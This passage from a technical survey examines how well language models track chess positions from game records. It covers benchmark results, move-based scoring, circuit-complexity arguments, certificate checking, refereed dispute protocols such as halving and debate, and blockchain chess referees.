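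Conventional chess software doesn't have this difficulty, because it stores the board and the rules explicitly. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, points out that only language models need to be tested on whether they can keep track of the pieces.

Requiring an exact match is strict, and it partly tests things that have little to do with tracking the position. PGN numbers each full move, so a model can copy the last field of the FEN line from the record, but it has to count the moves itself if the record lists only their start and end squares. The 1994 standard requires the en passant field to be filled in after every double pawn step, whereas Walker and Lyons fill it in only when an en passant capture is legal. A model that learned one convention could fail a test that uses the other, even if it places every piece correctly.

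The limit on transformers of fixed depth applies to a model that writes the FEN line straight away, but not to one that first works through the game in writing. A FEN line begins with a8, so a model that answers straight away has to determine what stands there in a single pass through its layers, before it has written any notes. In the encoding with a rook and four queens, that square holds the answer to the S5 word problem. If the model works through the game first, the network runs again for each new token and can read what it has already written.

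### The same games in two notations

The earliest of these tests gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. In *ChessGPT*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) took short, medium and long games between real players and wrote each one both as two-square moves and as PGN. They scored a model's FEN line by its Levenshtein distance from the correct one, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one line into the other. They converted this distance to a similarity between 0 and 100 per cent.

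Two of the models, LLaMA-7B and RedPajama-Base-3B, were general language models. The other two were versions of ChessGPT, a 2.8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on chess games and writing about chess. Its training data included conversions from both notations to FEN.

| Model | Two-square: short | Two-square: medium | Two-square: long | PGN: short | PGN: medium | PGN: long |
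|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| RedPajama | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| ChessGPT-Base | 95.1 | 89.9 | 85.7 | 96.7 | 94.8 | 95.4 |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 95.7 | 88.6 | 81.4 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 82.7 |

The general models' scores, all below 10 per cent, are too low to show that the models could not track the whole board, which is how Feng and colleagues read them. After the nine plies above, a model that ignored the moves and copied out the starting position would score about 70 per cent. The general models probably wrote something other than a FEN line, or kept writing long after it. When the researchers asked only where a given piece could legally go, the same two models named a legal square in just over half of the long games.

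The wording of the request affected even ChessGPT-Base. It scored above 94 per cent on PGN records in the formal test, but could not give a coherent answer when the researchers asked it in ordinary language to convert PGN to FEN.

ChessGPT-Base lost more than nine points between short and long games on two-square records, but just over one on PGN records of the same games. This difference is what one would expect if naming the piece makes a long record easier to follow. If similarity is measured against the length of the line, 85.7 per cent means about nine wrong characters in a 62-character line, and 95.4 per cent means about three.

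The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notation, though. PGN also marks captures and checks and numbers the moves. ChessGPT was trained on many annotated PGN games, so it may have been more familiar with that format. The advantage nearly disappears in ChessGPT-Chat, the version adapted for conversation, which scored 82.7 per cent on long PGN records and 81.4 per cent on long two-square ones.

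Later tests have mostly used one notation each. PGN2FEN uses standard notation and *ChessQA* uses two-square notation, but they differ in so many other ways that comparing their scores would not reveal the effect of notation. Nobody seems to have published a test of general models on full notation, the form in which last-write lookups recover every piece.

### Scoring a position by the moves it allows

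Text similarity is a poor guide to whether a predicted position can be used to judge legality. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a position that is correct except for a missing king. It has 63 of the 64 squares right, and its FEN may differ from the true one by a single character, but chess cannot be played from it.

Their alternative compares the moves that the predicted and true positions allow. A program plays m plies from the predicted position, choosing uniformly at random among the legal moves at each ply, and checks whether the same sequence would be legal from the true position. The share of sequences that pass is the precision, p_m. The recall, r_m, is the share of sequences generated from the true position that are also legal from the predicted one.

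A small position shows how differently two misplaced pieces can count. White has a king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a knight on c3. Black has a king on g8, pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and a rook on c8. It is White's turn:

`2r3k1/5ppp/8/8/8/2N5/5PPP/6K1 w - - 0 1`

White has sixteen legal moves: two with the king, six with the pawns and eight with the knight. Suppose one model puts Black's h-pawn on h6 instead of h7, and another puts Black's rook on c1 instead of c8, so that each gets 62 of the 64 squares right.

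All sixteen of White's moves are legal on both boards, so the misplaced pawn affects only Black's replies. On the predicted board, Black has 18 replies if the knight stayed on c3 and 20 if it moved. Two of these, h6h5 and moving the king to h7, are impossible on the true board, and the rest are the same on both.

The misplaced rook gives check along the first rank. White's king has no safe square, so the only legal move on the predicted board is to block with the knight on d1. That move is also legal on the true board, so precision after one ply is perfect, but recall is one in sixteen. After this move, Black has 18 replies on the predicted board, and ten of them move a rook that is on a different square on the true board.

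| Error | Precision, one ply | Recall, one ply | Precision, two plies | Recall, two plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black pawn on h6 instead of h7 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 89% |
| Black rook on c1 instead of c8 | 100% | 6% | 44% | 2.5% |

An error in the side to move would be worse than either. It changes one letter of the FEN line and leaves all 64 squares correct, but every move then belongs to the wrong player, so precision and recall are both zero.

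Looking several plies ahead makes the measure more sensitive, because an error that doesn't affect the next move may affect a later one. The score therefore also differs from accuracy on a legality query. A model that put the h-pawn on h6 could still judge every possible next move for White correctly, but it would lose marks for Black's replies.

### GPT-4o on longer and longer games

Harang and colleagues applied the measure to GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024. They took 10,000 Lichess games in five groups of 2,000, cut the games in each group to a different length, from 5 to 50 moves, and asked the model for the FEN line. They scored the answers four plies ahead.

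Average precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest records to 0.015 for the longest. If the decline was steady, it halved roughly every eight or nine moves. Random positions five moves into a game scored about 0.0008, so GPT-4o had clearly extracted some information from the short records.

The scores look harsh because they depend on four plies of lookahead. If the moves at each ply were equally likely to fit, a score of 0.6 would mean that 88 per cent of them fit, and 0.015 would mean 35 per cent. But a model could also average 0.6 by getting six positions in ten exactly right and the others badly wrong, and the averages do not distinguish between these cases.

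Low scores are also hard to measure by sampling. At a score of 0.015, only about one random sequence in 67 fits at all four plies. To avoid wasting most of their samples, Harang and colleagues estimate the share of moves that fit at each ply, given that the earlier ones did, and multiply the four shares. In the example with the rook, the shares for two plies are 100 and 44 per cent. In their tests, this gave much steadier estimates than counting the sequences that fit at every ply.

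The paper also reports that the probability of producing a legal next move stayed near one even in long games. This is hard to reconcile with a four-ply precision of 0.015, unless the probability refers only to moves that GPT-4o would choose. If so, the model could still find a legal move when it could no longer write out the position. Models trained on chess records showed the same gap.

Harang and colleagues also compared their precision scores with edit distance, using Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two scores rank the same answers on a scale from −1 to 1. Over all the games it was 0.69, a strong agreement, but much of that came from mixing short games with long ones. Within groups of equal length, the agreement weakened as the games got longer, until the two measures were almost unrelated, so a high similarity score is least informative for long games.

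GPT-4o's decline more likely comes from too little training on this task than from its fixed depth. These were ordinary games in standard notation, and Karvonen's 16-layer model, trained only on such games, kept an almost complete board in its internal state. Harang and colleagues caution that prompt wording or a request for intermediate steps can change the results substantially, and that a failed reconstruction may come from a formatting error. A correct reconstruction is strong evidence that a model has tracked the game, but a wrong one is weaker evidence that it hasn't.

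### Which errors should grow

Published scores show that answers get worse as games get longer, but the similarity and precision scores don't separate misplaced pieces from wrong flags and counters. With standard notation, a model should make few errors about the square where a piece arrives, but it can more easily get the square the piece left wrong. If it picks the wrong rook for Rh4, it leaves a rook on a square that should be empty and removes one that should have stayed. Both errors last until a later move corrects them, so errors can accumulate.

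Accuracy should fall less for the flags and the count of plies since the last capture or pawn move, because recovering them rarely requires tracing a piece. A test that reported accuracy on these parts separately, ply by ply, could show whether general models follow this pattern. It would also show whether two models with the same exact-match score fail for the same reason.

### A few moves from a known position

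*ChessQA* includes three tasks in which the model is given a FEN line and a list of moves, each written as a start square and an end square, and must give the resulting FEN line exactly. The records are short, with 1–5, 6–10 or 11–15 plies. Fifteen plies name at most 30 squares, so a model can copy much of the answer from the starting FEN line, and no piece can have moved more than eight times.

Strong models of 2025 handled such questions well if they could reason first. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on scored 97 per cent over the benchmark's eleven tasks on basic rules, which include these three and have 1,100 questions in total. If the questions are divided equally among the tasks, GPT-5 got at least 87 per cent of the position-updating questions right, even if all its errors were in those tasks. The result can't be assumed to hold for complete games, where there is no recent position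 to start from and the record may be five or twenty times as long.

The researchers ran six models with and without reasoning. Over all fifty tasks, many of which test tactics or judgement instead of tracking, reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 44.0 to 79.3 per cent. The gain was about 17 points for DeepSeek V3.1 and 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Comparing results with reasoning on and off does not separate answers given in one pass from answers given after written work. With reasoning off, a model could still write up to 8,192 tokens. GPT-5 averaged 1,236 tokens in that setting and 9,142 with reasoning on. A FEN line takes only a few dozen, so GPT-5 often wrote out some of its intermediate work in both settings. To test the fixed-depth limit, researchers would have to make the model begin its reply with the position and prevent any hidden reasoning beforehand.

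In some of its wrong answers, GPT-5 misread the board supplied in the prompt, putting a knight on the wrong square or inventing a piece. So when a model gives an incorrect FEN line after a list of moves, it may have made a mistake in following the moves or in reading the position they started from. Using games that begin from the standard starting position mostly removes the second problem, because every model has learned that position well.

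### Models released in 2026

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are no longer leading models, and there seem to be no published scores for 2026 models on reconstructing a position from a complete game record. The newer models' success at mathematics does not show how well they would do, and neither do most recent chess tests. For example, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) gives models the position and a list of the legal moves.

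The test by Guo and colleagues described earlier is the closest test of the underlying skill. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each answered fewer than half of its questions about unnamed items that moved among slots. A chess game is much shorter than the logs in that test, and standard notation names the pieces, so the same models could probably do better with a game record.

*RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the reverse task of working out how a game reached a given position. Some problems required a complete game of an exact length, from 35 to 60 plies. Astra gave the required answer in 2 of 24 attempts without tools and 6 of 24 when it could run code. Pricope chose most of the twelve problems after seeing earlier results, keeping ones that had gone wrong, so the scores do not estimate Astra's general ability at such problems.

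In one failure, Astra was asked for a 45-ply game and could run code. It produced a legal game of 47 plies that ended in the right position, then argued that 45 was impossible because a pawn on g6 would always block a bishop's path. In a known 45-ply solution, the bishop crosses g6 before the pawn gets there, but Astra failed to consider a different order of moves. This failure had little to do with following moves. Reconstructing a position from a record requires no search of this kind, because the record gives the order.

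A model that works through a game in writing, move by move, avoids the limit on depth, but it has to get every update right. If each update is correct 99.9 per cent of the time and errors never cancel out, the final position is right in 92 per cent of 80-ply games and 74 per cent of 300-ply games. At 99 per cent accuracy per update, the figures fall to 45 and 5 per cent.

Evidence from outside chess suggests that this is a practical problem. In *SokoBench*, Monti and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models simplified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Performance fell consistently once a solution needed more than 25 moves, and the researchers think the models may have made errors they could not recover from. Access to planning software helped only modestly. The researchers suggest that more room to reason may not be enough for simple but long tracking tasks.

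*LongCoT*, by Motwani, Nichols and colleagues, reports a similar weakness in language models, tested on 2,500 problems from chess, mathematics, chemistry, computer science and logic. Leading models could manage each step on its own, but a full solution takes tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. When the benchmark came out, GPT 5.2 solved 9.8 per cent of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1 per cent, though newer models have since replaced both. The problems also require a model to plan how the steps fit together, whereas a game record gives the steps in order, and an eighty-ply game needs only eighty updates.

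## Recorded positions as certificates: checking a long game one step at a time

A reader who has only the moves of a game must apply them in order to find the current position. If the record also gives the position after every ply, as a model's written work may do, the reader only has to confirm the current position, and can check the updates in any order or all at once. The recorded positions are a certificate, meaning extra information that makes a claim about the record easier to check.

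### A separate test for every ply

Let P(0) be the first position in the record, m(i) the move at ply i, and P(i) the position given after that move. One link of the chain consists of P(i − 1), m(i) and P(i). The link is valid if the move is legal in the first position and produces exactly the second. It must leave all unaffected squares alone, change the side to move, and update the castling rights and any en passant possibility. The chain is correct if it begins at the right position and all its links are valid:

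`correct ⇔ P(0) = start ∧ ∀i link(P(i − 1), m(i), P(i))`

A legal move leads from a given position to only one other. So if P(i − 1) is the true position and link i is valid, P(i) is the true position too. Since P(0) is true, every position in the record is true if all the links are valid.

Each test has a fixed size. A square has thirteen possible contents, which fit in four bits, so the board takes 256 bits. The side to move takes one more bit, castling rights take four, and the file of a possible en passant capture takes four, for a total of 265 bits per position. A move recorded as its start and end squares takes 15 bits, including three for a promotion. A link test reads two positions and the move between them, so it reads 545 bits whether it is at ply 3 or ply 3,000. This count leaves out FEN's two counters, which matter only for draws.

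Checking a 300-ply record takes 300 copies of the same small circuit, a test of the first position, and one AND gate to combine the results. A longer record needs more copies and a wider AND gate but no more depth, so the check is in AC0. A legality query adds a small test of the queried move against the last position.

Without the recorded positions, the same query in two-square notation is NC1-complete, so no AC0 circuit can answer it. Checking a certificate is therefore provably easier here than finding the answer without one. Playing through the moves produces the certificate, with one update per ply.

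### One false position in three plies

The game with a rook and four queens shows where checking exposes a false position. Black moves first, and the first three plies are a8a7, a1b1 and c8c6. The table gives the top three ranks of each position in FEN notation. White's king and pawns are on the lower ranks.

| Ply | Move | True position | One position false | False position, then a consistent continuation |
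|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | rqqqq3/7k/8 | rqqqq3/7k/8 | rqqqq3/7k/8 |
| 1 | a8a7 | 1qqqq3/r6k/8 | 1qqqq3/r6k/8 | 1qqqq3/r6k/8 |
| 2 | a1b1 | 1qqqq3/r6k/8 | 1qrqq3/q6k/8 | 1qrqq3/q6k/8 |
| 3 | c8c6 | 1q1qq3/r6k/2q5 | 1q1qq3/r6k/2q5 | 1q1qq3/q6k/2r5 |

In the fourth column, the position after ply 2 has the rook on a7 and the queen on c8 swapped. Link 2 fails because White's king moving from a1 to b1 cannot affect either square. Link 3 also fails. From the false position, c8c6 should put the rook on c6 and leave the queen on a7, but the position after ply 3 has the queen on c6 and the rook on a7.

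A more careful forger would adjust the position after ply 3 to fit the false one, as in the last column. Link 3 is then valid, and the forger can continue like this for hundreds of plies. Only link 2 is wrong, yet every position after it is false. A checker therefore has to test every link, because testing 30 out of 300 at random would miss a single bad link nine times in ten.

### Why the final position is not enough

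The last position in the forged chain looks normal, and a different record could lead to it. A reader who has only that position and the list of moves must still work out whether those moves lead to it.

Checking a claimed final position against the bare record is as hard as finding the position from scratch. Suppose a record encodes a list of permutations, and someone claims that it ends with the rook on a8 and the queens on b8 to e8. A circuit that could check this claim against the bare record would also solve the yes-or-no version of the S5 word problem. The proof consists of the links from each position to the next, which the final position alone does not include.

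Because of a misprint, the two versions of FIDE's sample game put White's queen on different squares. If the long version had come with the positions from the short one, the error would have shown up at ply 15, where the move puts the queen on d3 but the position has it on e3.

A record can also store fewer positions, such as one every ten plies. A 300-ply game then needs 30 positions, and each test reads two positions and the ten moves between them, 680 bits in all. The depth stays fixed as long as the spacing is fixed.

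### One piece letter for each move

A much smaller certificate is one letter per ply naming the piece that moves, so that a8a7 becomes R a8a7. The checker verifies each letter with a last-write lookup, which finds the most recent earlier entry that touched the move's origin square. If that entry ended on the square, it must have the same letter and belong to the same player. If it started there, the square is empty and the check fails. If no earlier entry touched the square, the letter must match the piece that started the game there.

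Earlier, tracing the piece that played c8c7 at ply 13 took four hops, each of which began where the previous one ended. With letters, the same four comparisons can all happen at once:

| Ply | Entry | Last entry to touch the origin square | Letter it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R a8a7 | None, and a rook starts on a8 | R |
| 5 | R a7c7 | Ply 1, R a8a7 | R |
| 9 | R c7c8 | Ply 5, R a7c7 | R |
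| 13 | R c8c7 | Ply 9, R c7c8 | R |

Suppose a forger wants the record to show the piece on c7 as a queen. If the forger changes the letter at ply 13 to Q, the check at ply 13 fails because ply 9 still has an R. If the forger also changes ply 9, the check at ply 9 fails instead. If the forger changes all four letters, the check at ply 1 fails because a8 started with a rook.

The general proof is by induction on the ply. No entry comes before ply 1, so the letter at ply 1 must match a piece in the starting position and is therefore true. Suppose that all the letters before ply i are true and the check at ply i passes. The piece that moves at ply i either started on its square or arrived there at an earlier ply j. If it started there, the check compares its letter with the starting position. If it arrived at ply j, the check compares its letter with the one at ply j, which is true by assumption.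 Either way, the letter at ply i is true.

This argument assumes that the moves are legal. The circuit that checks legality in full notation can also test this assumption, because everything before the first wrong letter or illegal move is correct.

Full notation in effect adds this certificate to two-square notation. A player who writes Ng1-f3 has already identified the piece by looking at the board, and the reader only has to confirm that it is a knight.

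### The size of the two certificates

The FEN line after nine plies of the sample game has 62 characters. Lines usually get shorter as pieces leave the board, so the FEN figure below is probably an overestimate. The bit counts use the compact encoding described above, without FEN's counters.

| Part of a 300-ply record | Characters | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two-square moves | 1,200 | 4,500 |
| One piece letter per ply | 300 | 900 |
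| One position per ply | 18,600 | 79,500 |

The letters make the record a quarter longer, while the positions make it more than sixteen times as long. But each test on a chain of positions reads only one link, whereas a letter check may have to search the whole record for the last entry that touched a square. That search needs a wider circuit as the record grows, but not a deeper one.

### Letters for castling, en passant and promotion

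Special moves change squares beyond the two named in the move, or change the piece itself. The letter shows all of these effects, so the checker can count them as further writes.

| Entry | How the checker recognises it | What later checks find |
|---|---|---|
| K e1g1 | A king moves two squares | King on g1, rook on f1, e1 and h1 empty |
| P d7d5, then P e5d6 | A pawn captures on the square that an enemy pawn has just crossed | White pawn on d6, d5 and e5 empty |
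| P e7e8q | The entry ends with a promotion letter | Queen on e8, e7 empty |

If White's rook later leaves f1, for example, the last entry to involve that square is the castling move, and the rook's move must begin with R even though the castling entry begins with K. When a pawn promotes to a queen, the first letter of the entry names the piece that leaves e7 and the last letter names the piece that arrives on e8, so the next move from e8 must begin with Q.

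The induction still works with these changes because the effect of each special move depends only on its own entry and the one before. By the time we reach ply i in the proof, we have already shown that both entries are true.

### Settling a dispute in nine rounds

A checker with less time can leave most of the computation to two people who disagree. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same 300-ply record and accept the same starting position, but give different final positions. The checker asks both for the position after ply 150. If their answers match, a disagreement must arise later; otherwise, one has arisen by then. The checker keeps halving the stretch between a ply where they agree and a later one where they don't.

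If their positions first differ after ply 125, the search runs like this:

| Round | Ply asked about | Same answer? | Latest agreement | Earliest known difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | No | 0 | 150 |
| 2 | 75 | Yes | 75 | 150 |
| 3 | 112 | Yes | 112 | 150 |
| 4 | 131 | No | 112 | 131 |
| 5 | 121 | Yes | 121 | 131 |
| 6 | 126 | No | 121 | 126 |
| 7 | 123 | Yes | 123 | 126 |
| 8 | 124 | Yes | 124 | 126 |
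| 9 | 125 | No | 124 | 125 |

The referee then plays the move at ply 125 from the position both accept after ply 124. At most one of them can have the right result. Nine rounds are always enough for 300 plies, because nine halvings cover up to 512 plies, while eight cover only 256. If the record may contain an illegal move, "already illegal" must be a permitted answer.

A party who lies erratically could give positions that differ from the other party's, then match, then differ again. The search may then miss the first difference, but it still ends at a ply where the two parties go from agreeing to disagreeing, which is all the referee needs.

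An honest party always wins. If Alice is honest, the positions she gives after plies 124 and 125 are both correct. Bob has accepted the first and rejected the second, so he fails the referee's test. If both are lying, they may have accepted a false position after ply 124, and the winner's final position may be wrong too. The full chain of positions avoids this problem because its checker tests every link and doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

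### Where the halving method comes from

The method belongs to research on how a weak computer can hand work to stronger ones it does not trust. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) describe a protocol in which a client gives the same computation to several servers and is guaranteed the right answer as long as at least one is honest. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the computation's length. They also built a prototype, Quin, which handled ordinary Windows programs, and tested it on commercial cloud services.

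A computer's state includes all its memory, so the servers send hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. The method relies on a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Hashing would save almost nothing in chess, where a position takes 265 bits and a SHA-256 hash, a common type, takes 256.

Hashes are still useful for preventing each party from changing its account of the game. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, required everyone to commit in advance to all the intermediate states. They used a Merkle tree, in which each hash is computed from the two below it, so the top hash commits a party to everything underneath. For a 300-ply game, the tree would have 512 places at the bottom and nine levels of branches, and the referee's search would go down one level per round.

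The commitment matters when many people take part. Without it, a dishonest player could join the honest side by giving the correct final position, then lose the dispute on purpose by giving false answers about intermediate positions. Players who commit to the same history can form a team, and any member can answer for the others without being able to betray them. The teams then meet in a knockout tournament. Nehab and Teixeira tested this with a single honest party, which won against 279 dishonest machines on a 248-step computation, about as long as a long chess game, and against 300 on one of more than ten billion steps.

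A later paper, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also presents a one-round method. It applies to any problem solvable by polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows no faster than a power of log n, if a program with very little memory can write out the circuits. Chess tracking in two-square notation qualifies in principle, but the circuit from the NC1 proof would be far too large to use.

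### Trading rounds for positions

The referee can also save rounds by asking for several positions at once. *BitVMX* (2024), a system for verifying computations on Bitcoin, splits the disputed stretch into n parts each time, so that l rounds can cover n^l steps. Applied to 300 plies, this gives the following choices:

| Parts per round | Rounds needed | Positions each party sends |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
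| 7 | 3 | 18 |
| 18 | 2 | 34 |
| 300 | 1 | 299 |

The last row would often be the sensible choice for chess, since 299 positions fit into about ten kilobytes. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar choice for disputes about neural network training. It compares fewer than 100 checkpoints at a time and finds that sending all the hashes in one round is more efficient than halving the range repeatedly. It then searches the disputed training step for the first disputed operation, such as a single matrix multiplication, and the referee repeats only that operation.

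Arun and colleagues also had to keep honest parties from getting different results. Different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round the result differently, so the researchers wrote software that fixes the order. Chess has no rounding, but honest parties could still record the same position differently in FEN's en passant field, so they have to agree on one of its two conventions before comparing positions.

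If Alice has sent her whole chain, Bob doesn't have to send one. He can play through the game himself and name the first ply at which her link is invalid, and the referee tests that link. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove a general form of this for circuits in *Debate is efficient with your time*. One side writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its output and its two inputs, which takes log2(s) + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates, or 23 bits for about a million gates. They study debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two models argue before a human judge, and want to use as little of the judge's time as possible.

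The same kind of exchange works with piece letters and removes the need to search the record. Bob names the ply whose letter he disputes and the earlier ply at which he says the piece arrived on its square. If another move touched the square in between, Alice refutes him by naming it. Otherwise the referee compares the letters at the two plies Bob named. If the piece had not moved before, Bob points to the starting position instead of an earlier ply.

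A reader with many legality queries about one game can save even more work. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), a verifier asks two competing parties each question and looks up an answer itself only the first time they disagree. The lookup shows which party lied, and the verifier relies on the other from then on. This again assumes that one of the two is honest.

### Draws that the links do not detect

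A link covers only two neighbouring positions, so it can't show that the same position occurred 40 plies earlier. Detecting a repetition requires comparing whole positions, as described earlier. The positions are already in the record and comparing them takes only fixed depth, so the whole check remains in AC0. In a dispute, a player who claims a repetition can name the plies where the position occurred.

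The step-by-step check can cover the 75-move rule if each position also includes the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move. The test then confirms that this count returned to zero after a capture or pawn move and rose by one after any other move.

No such addition works for dead positions, because whether checkmate is still possible depends on moves nobody has played. A sequence of legal moves ending in checkmate certifies that a position is not dead, and a checker can test it move by move. But as the board grows, the length of such a sequence can grow exponentially. The helpmate problem is PSPACE-complete on boards of arbitrary size, so neither answer always has a certificate of manageable size unless NP, the class of problems with easily checked certificates, equals PSPACE.

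Two opponents can get around this by repeatedly halving the sequence of future moves instead of past ones. Alice claims that checkmate is possible and names the mating position and the position halfway there. Bob picks the half he doubts, Alice names its midpoint, and they continue until a single move is left for the referee to test. If her claim is false, at least one half is false at each step, and Bob can pick it. Even an exponentially long sequence takes only a polynomial number of rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the judge reads only a number of bits proportional to log n. However, their debaters have unlimited computing power, which Bob might well need to know which half to doubt.

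### Chess on blockchains

Programmers who put chess on a blockchain have a practical reason to check games with little computation. A blockchain is a ledger maintained by many computers, all of which repeat every calculation made on it. Chess programs for blockchains therefore try to keep most of the game off the ledger.

Most existing referees of this kind don't need to search by halving, because the players agree on each position as they go. On the game platform that SmartPy describes for the Tezos blockchain, the players put down a deposit and send each other signed moves directly. If they disagree, either can transfer the game to the blockchain, where a program enforces the rules. *Optimistic Chess*, an unfinished project, lets the players exchange signed positions. Either can submit the latest one with a move, and the program on the blockchain checks that move. The program has nothing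 to search for, because the last signed position is only one ply old.

SmartPy's chess rules also replace a hard check with an easy one. According to SmartPy's *Model*, a player's claim to be stalemated stands unless the opponent answers with a legal move for that player. This is easier to check because one legal move disproves stalemate, while proving it requires ruling out every move.

ETHGlobal's *zk chess*, a prize-winning hackathon project, comes closest to a chain of positions. It keeps only a hash of the board on the Mina blockchain. To update the hash, a player supplies a cryptographic proof that a legal move leads from the old board to the new one. The blockchain checks each proof as it arrives.

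Halving comes into chess through Cartesi, a company whose system runs whole programs away from the blockchain. Nehab and Teixeira, who both worked with Cartesi, write that its virtual machine was designed for the dispute method of Canetti and colleagues. Cartesi's *Ultrachess* is an early-stage project built on this system that lets people bet on games and enter their own chess engines. The steps in a dispute would be machine instructions, not plies. Halving is far more useful for these because an engine may execute billions of instructions to choose one move, and ten billion steps need only 34 rounds. Cartesi's *Fraud-proof system* uses a chess engine as its example of a program whose results others must be able to challenge. There seems to be no published case of a real chess dispute settled this way.

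## What changes when a model is given the board or writes it out

A model that has the current position in its prompt does not need the game record. It only has to apply the rules of movement, so an illegal move is not the result of losing track of the game. The model may have misread the board or misapplied a rule, and many tests also count an answer in the wrong format as illegal.

### Playing with a board on request

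In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had language models play Black against an opponent that moved at random. Each chess turn starts a new conversation that contains no earlier moves. The model can ask for a text diagram of the board, ask for a list of the legal moves, or make a move. If it tries an illegal move, the error message includes the position's FEN line. A model loses the game if it gives three unusable answers in a row or takes ten turns of conversation without moving.

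Illegal moves were common in this set-up, even though the models did not have to track anything. Across 76 models, Kolasani and colleagues counted an average of 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves, plus 123 responses that the program could not interpret as an action. Some models chose an illegal move even when the list of legal moves was already in the conversation and they only had to copy one.

These averages include many weak models, 35 of which never completed a game. Among the 44 that did better, failures of this kind ended 72 per cent of the games played by ordinary models, but only 24 per cent of those played by reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI's o3, at medium effort, won every game.

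Kolasani and colleagues then changed the information they gave two reasoning models and ran 30 games with each version. The table gives the score as a percentage, with a draw counting as half a win.

| What the model could see | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Board diagram and legal moves, both on request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
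| Both always in the prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board on request, as a FEN line | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board as a FEN line, no list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Both on request, plus all earlier moves | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Both always in the prompt, plus all earlier moves | 66.7 | 95.0 |

Both models did better when they did not have to request information, so part of their difficulty was in using the requests. The board format made little difference to Grok 3 Mini but a large difference to o4-mini, which scored 73.3 per cent with the diagram and 95.0 per cent with FEN. FEN also gives the castling rights and any en passant square, which the diagram omits.

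Taking away the list of legal moves tests knowledge of the rules most directly. The version without the list also gives the board as FEN instead of a diagram, so the fair comparison is with the FEN version that keeps the list. An appendix makes this comparison, and without the list Grok 3 Mini's score falls by 27 points and o4-mini's by eight. Eight points is two and a half games out of 30, so the list may not have helped o4-mini much. The paper's main text reports an improvement for o4-mini, but it compares the version without the list to the standard one, which uses the diagram.

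Adding the earlier moves raised both scores when the models had to ask for the board, and slightly lowered both when everything was already in the prompt. The models also seemed to choose better moves when they could see the earlier ones. Grok 3 Mini's rate of serious blunders fell from 9.1 to 3.5 per cent and o4-mini's from 11.2 to 1.6 per cent.

### Illegal moves with the position in the prompt

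Newer models still make illegal moves even when the prompt gives them the position, mostly in positions unlike those in real games. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, put a FEN line in every prompt and asked for the best move. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds: well-known openings, positions after 20 random plies, and boards on which a program had placed the pieces at random. The table gives the percentage of answers that were not legal moves, with each model at its lowest reasoning setting.

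| Model | Known openings | After 20 random plies | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without cut-off answers | 2.2 | 16.8 | 54.3 |

Claude's answers had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers on scattered boards reached it. The last row leaves out those 200, but their positions were probably harder than the rest, so the row may understate how often Claude would have failed with a higher limit.

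The models of Balogh and Jelasity may have failed after random openings because they lost track of the pieces or because the positions were strange. In the middle column, general language models could see the board after 20 random plies and still gave illegal moves up to 17 per cent of the time. These rates don't apply to small models trained on chess, which are very different, but unfamiliar positions can clearly cause illegal moves even when a model doesn't have to track the pieces.

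In one published example, White is in check on a scattered board. GPT-3.5 promoted a pawn and GPT-5 captured with a knight, but both moves left the king in check. GPT-4o tried to move the pawn on b7 sideways to g7.

Pleiss and colleagues consider the rise in illegal moves their strongest evidence that the models generalise poorly, because the rules are the same in every position. They acknowledge that the kinds of position also differ in material and tactics. On a scattered board, for instance, the player to move may well be in check, which leaves few legal moves.

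Difficulty alone cannot explain error rates above 50 per cent, though, because a smaller specialised model does far better on similar boards. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters only on board games. On randomly generated boards, its preferred move was legal 99.6 per cent of the time. It could also list the legal moves, which answers every legality query about a position at once. On the same boards, 99.7 per cent of the moves it listed were legal, and it found 99.7 per cent of the legal moves. On positions from chess puzzles, the figures were 99.9 and 100.0 per cent.

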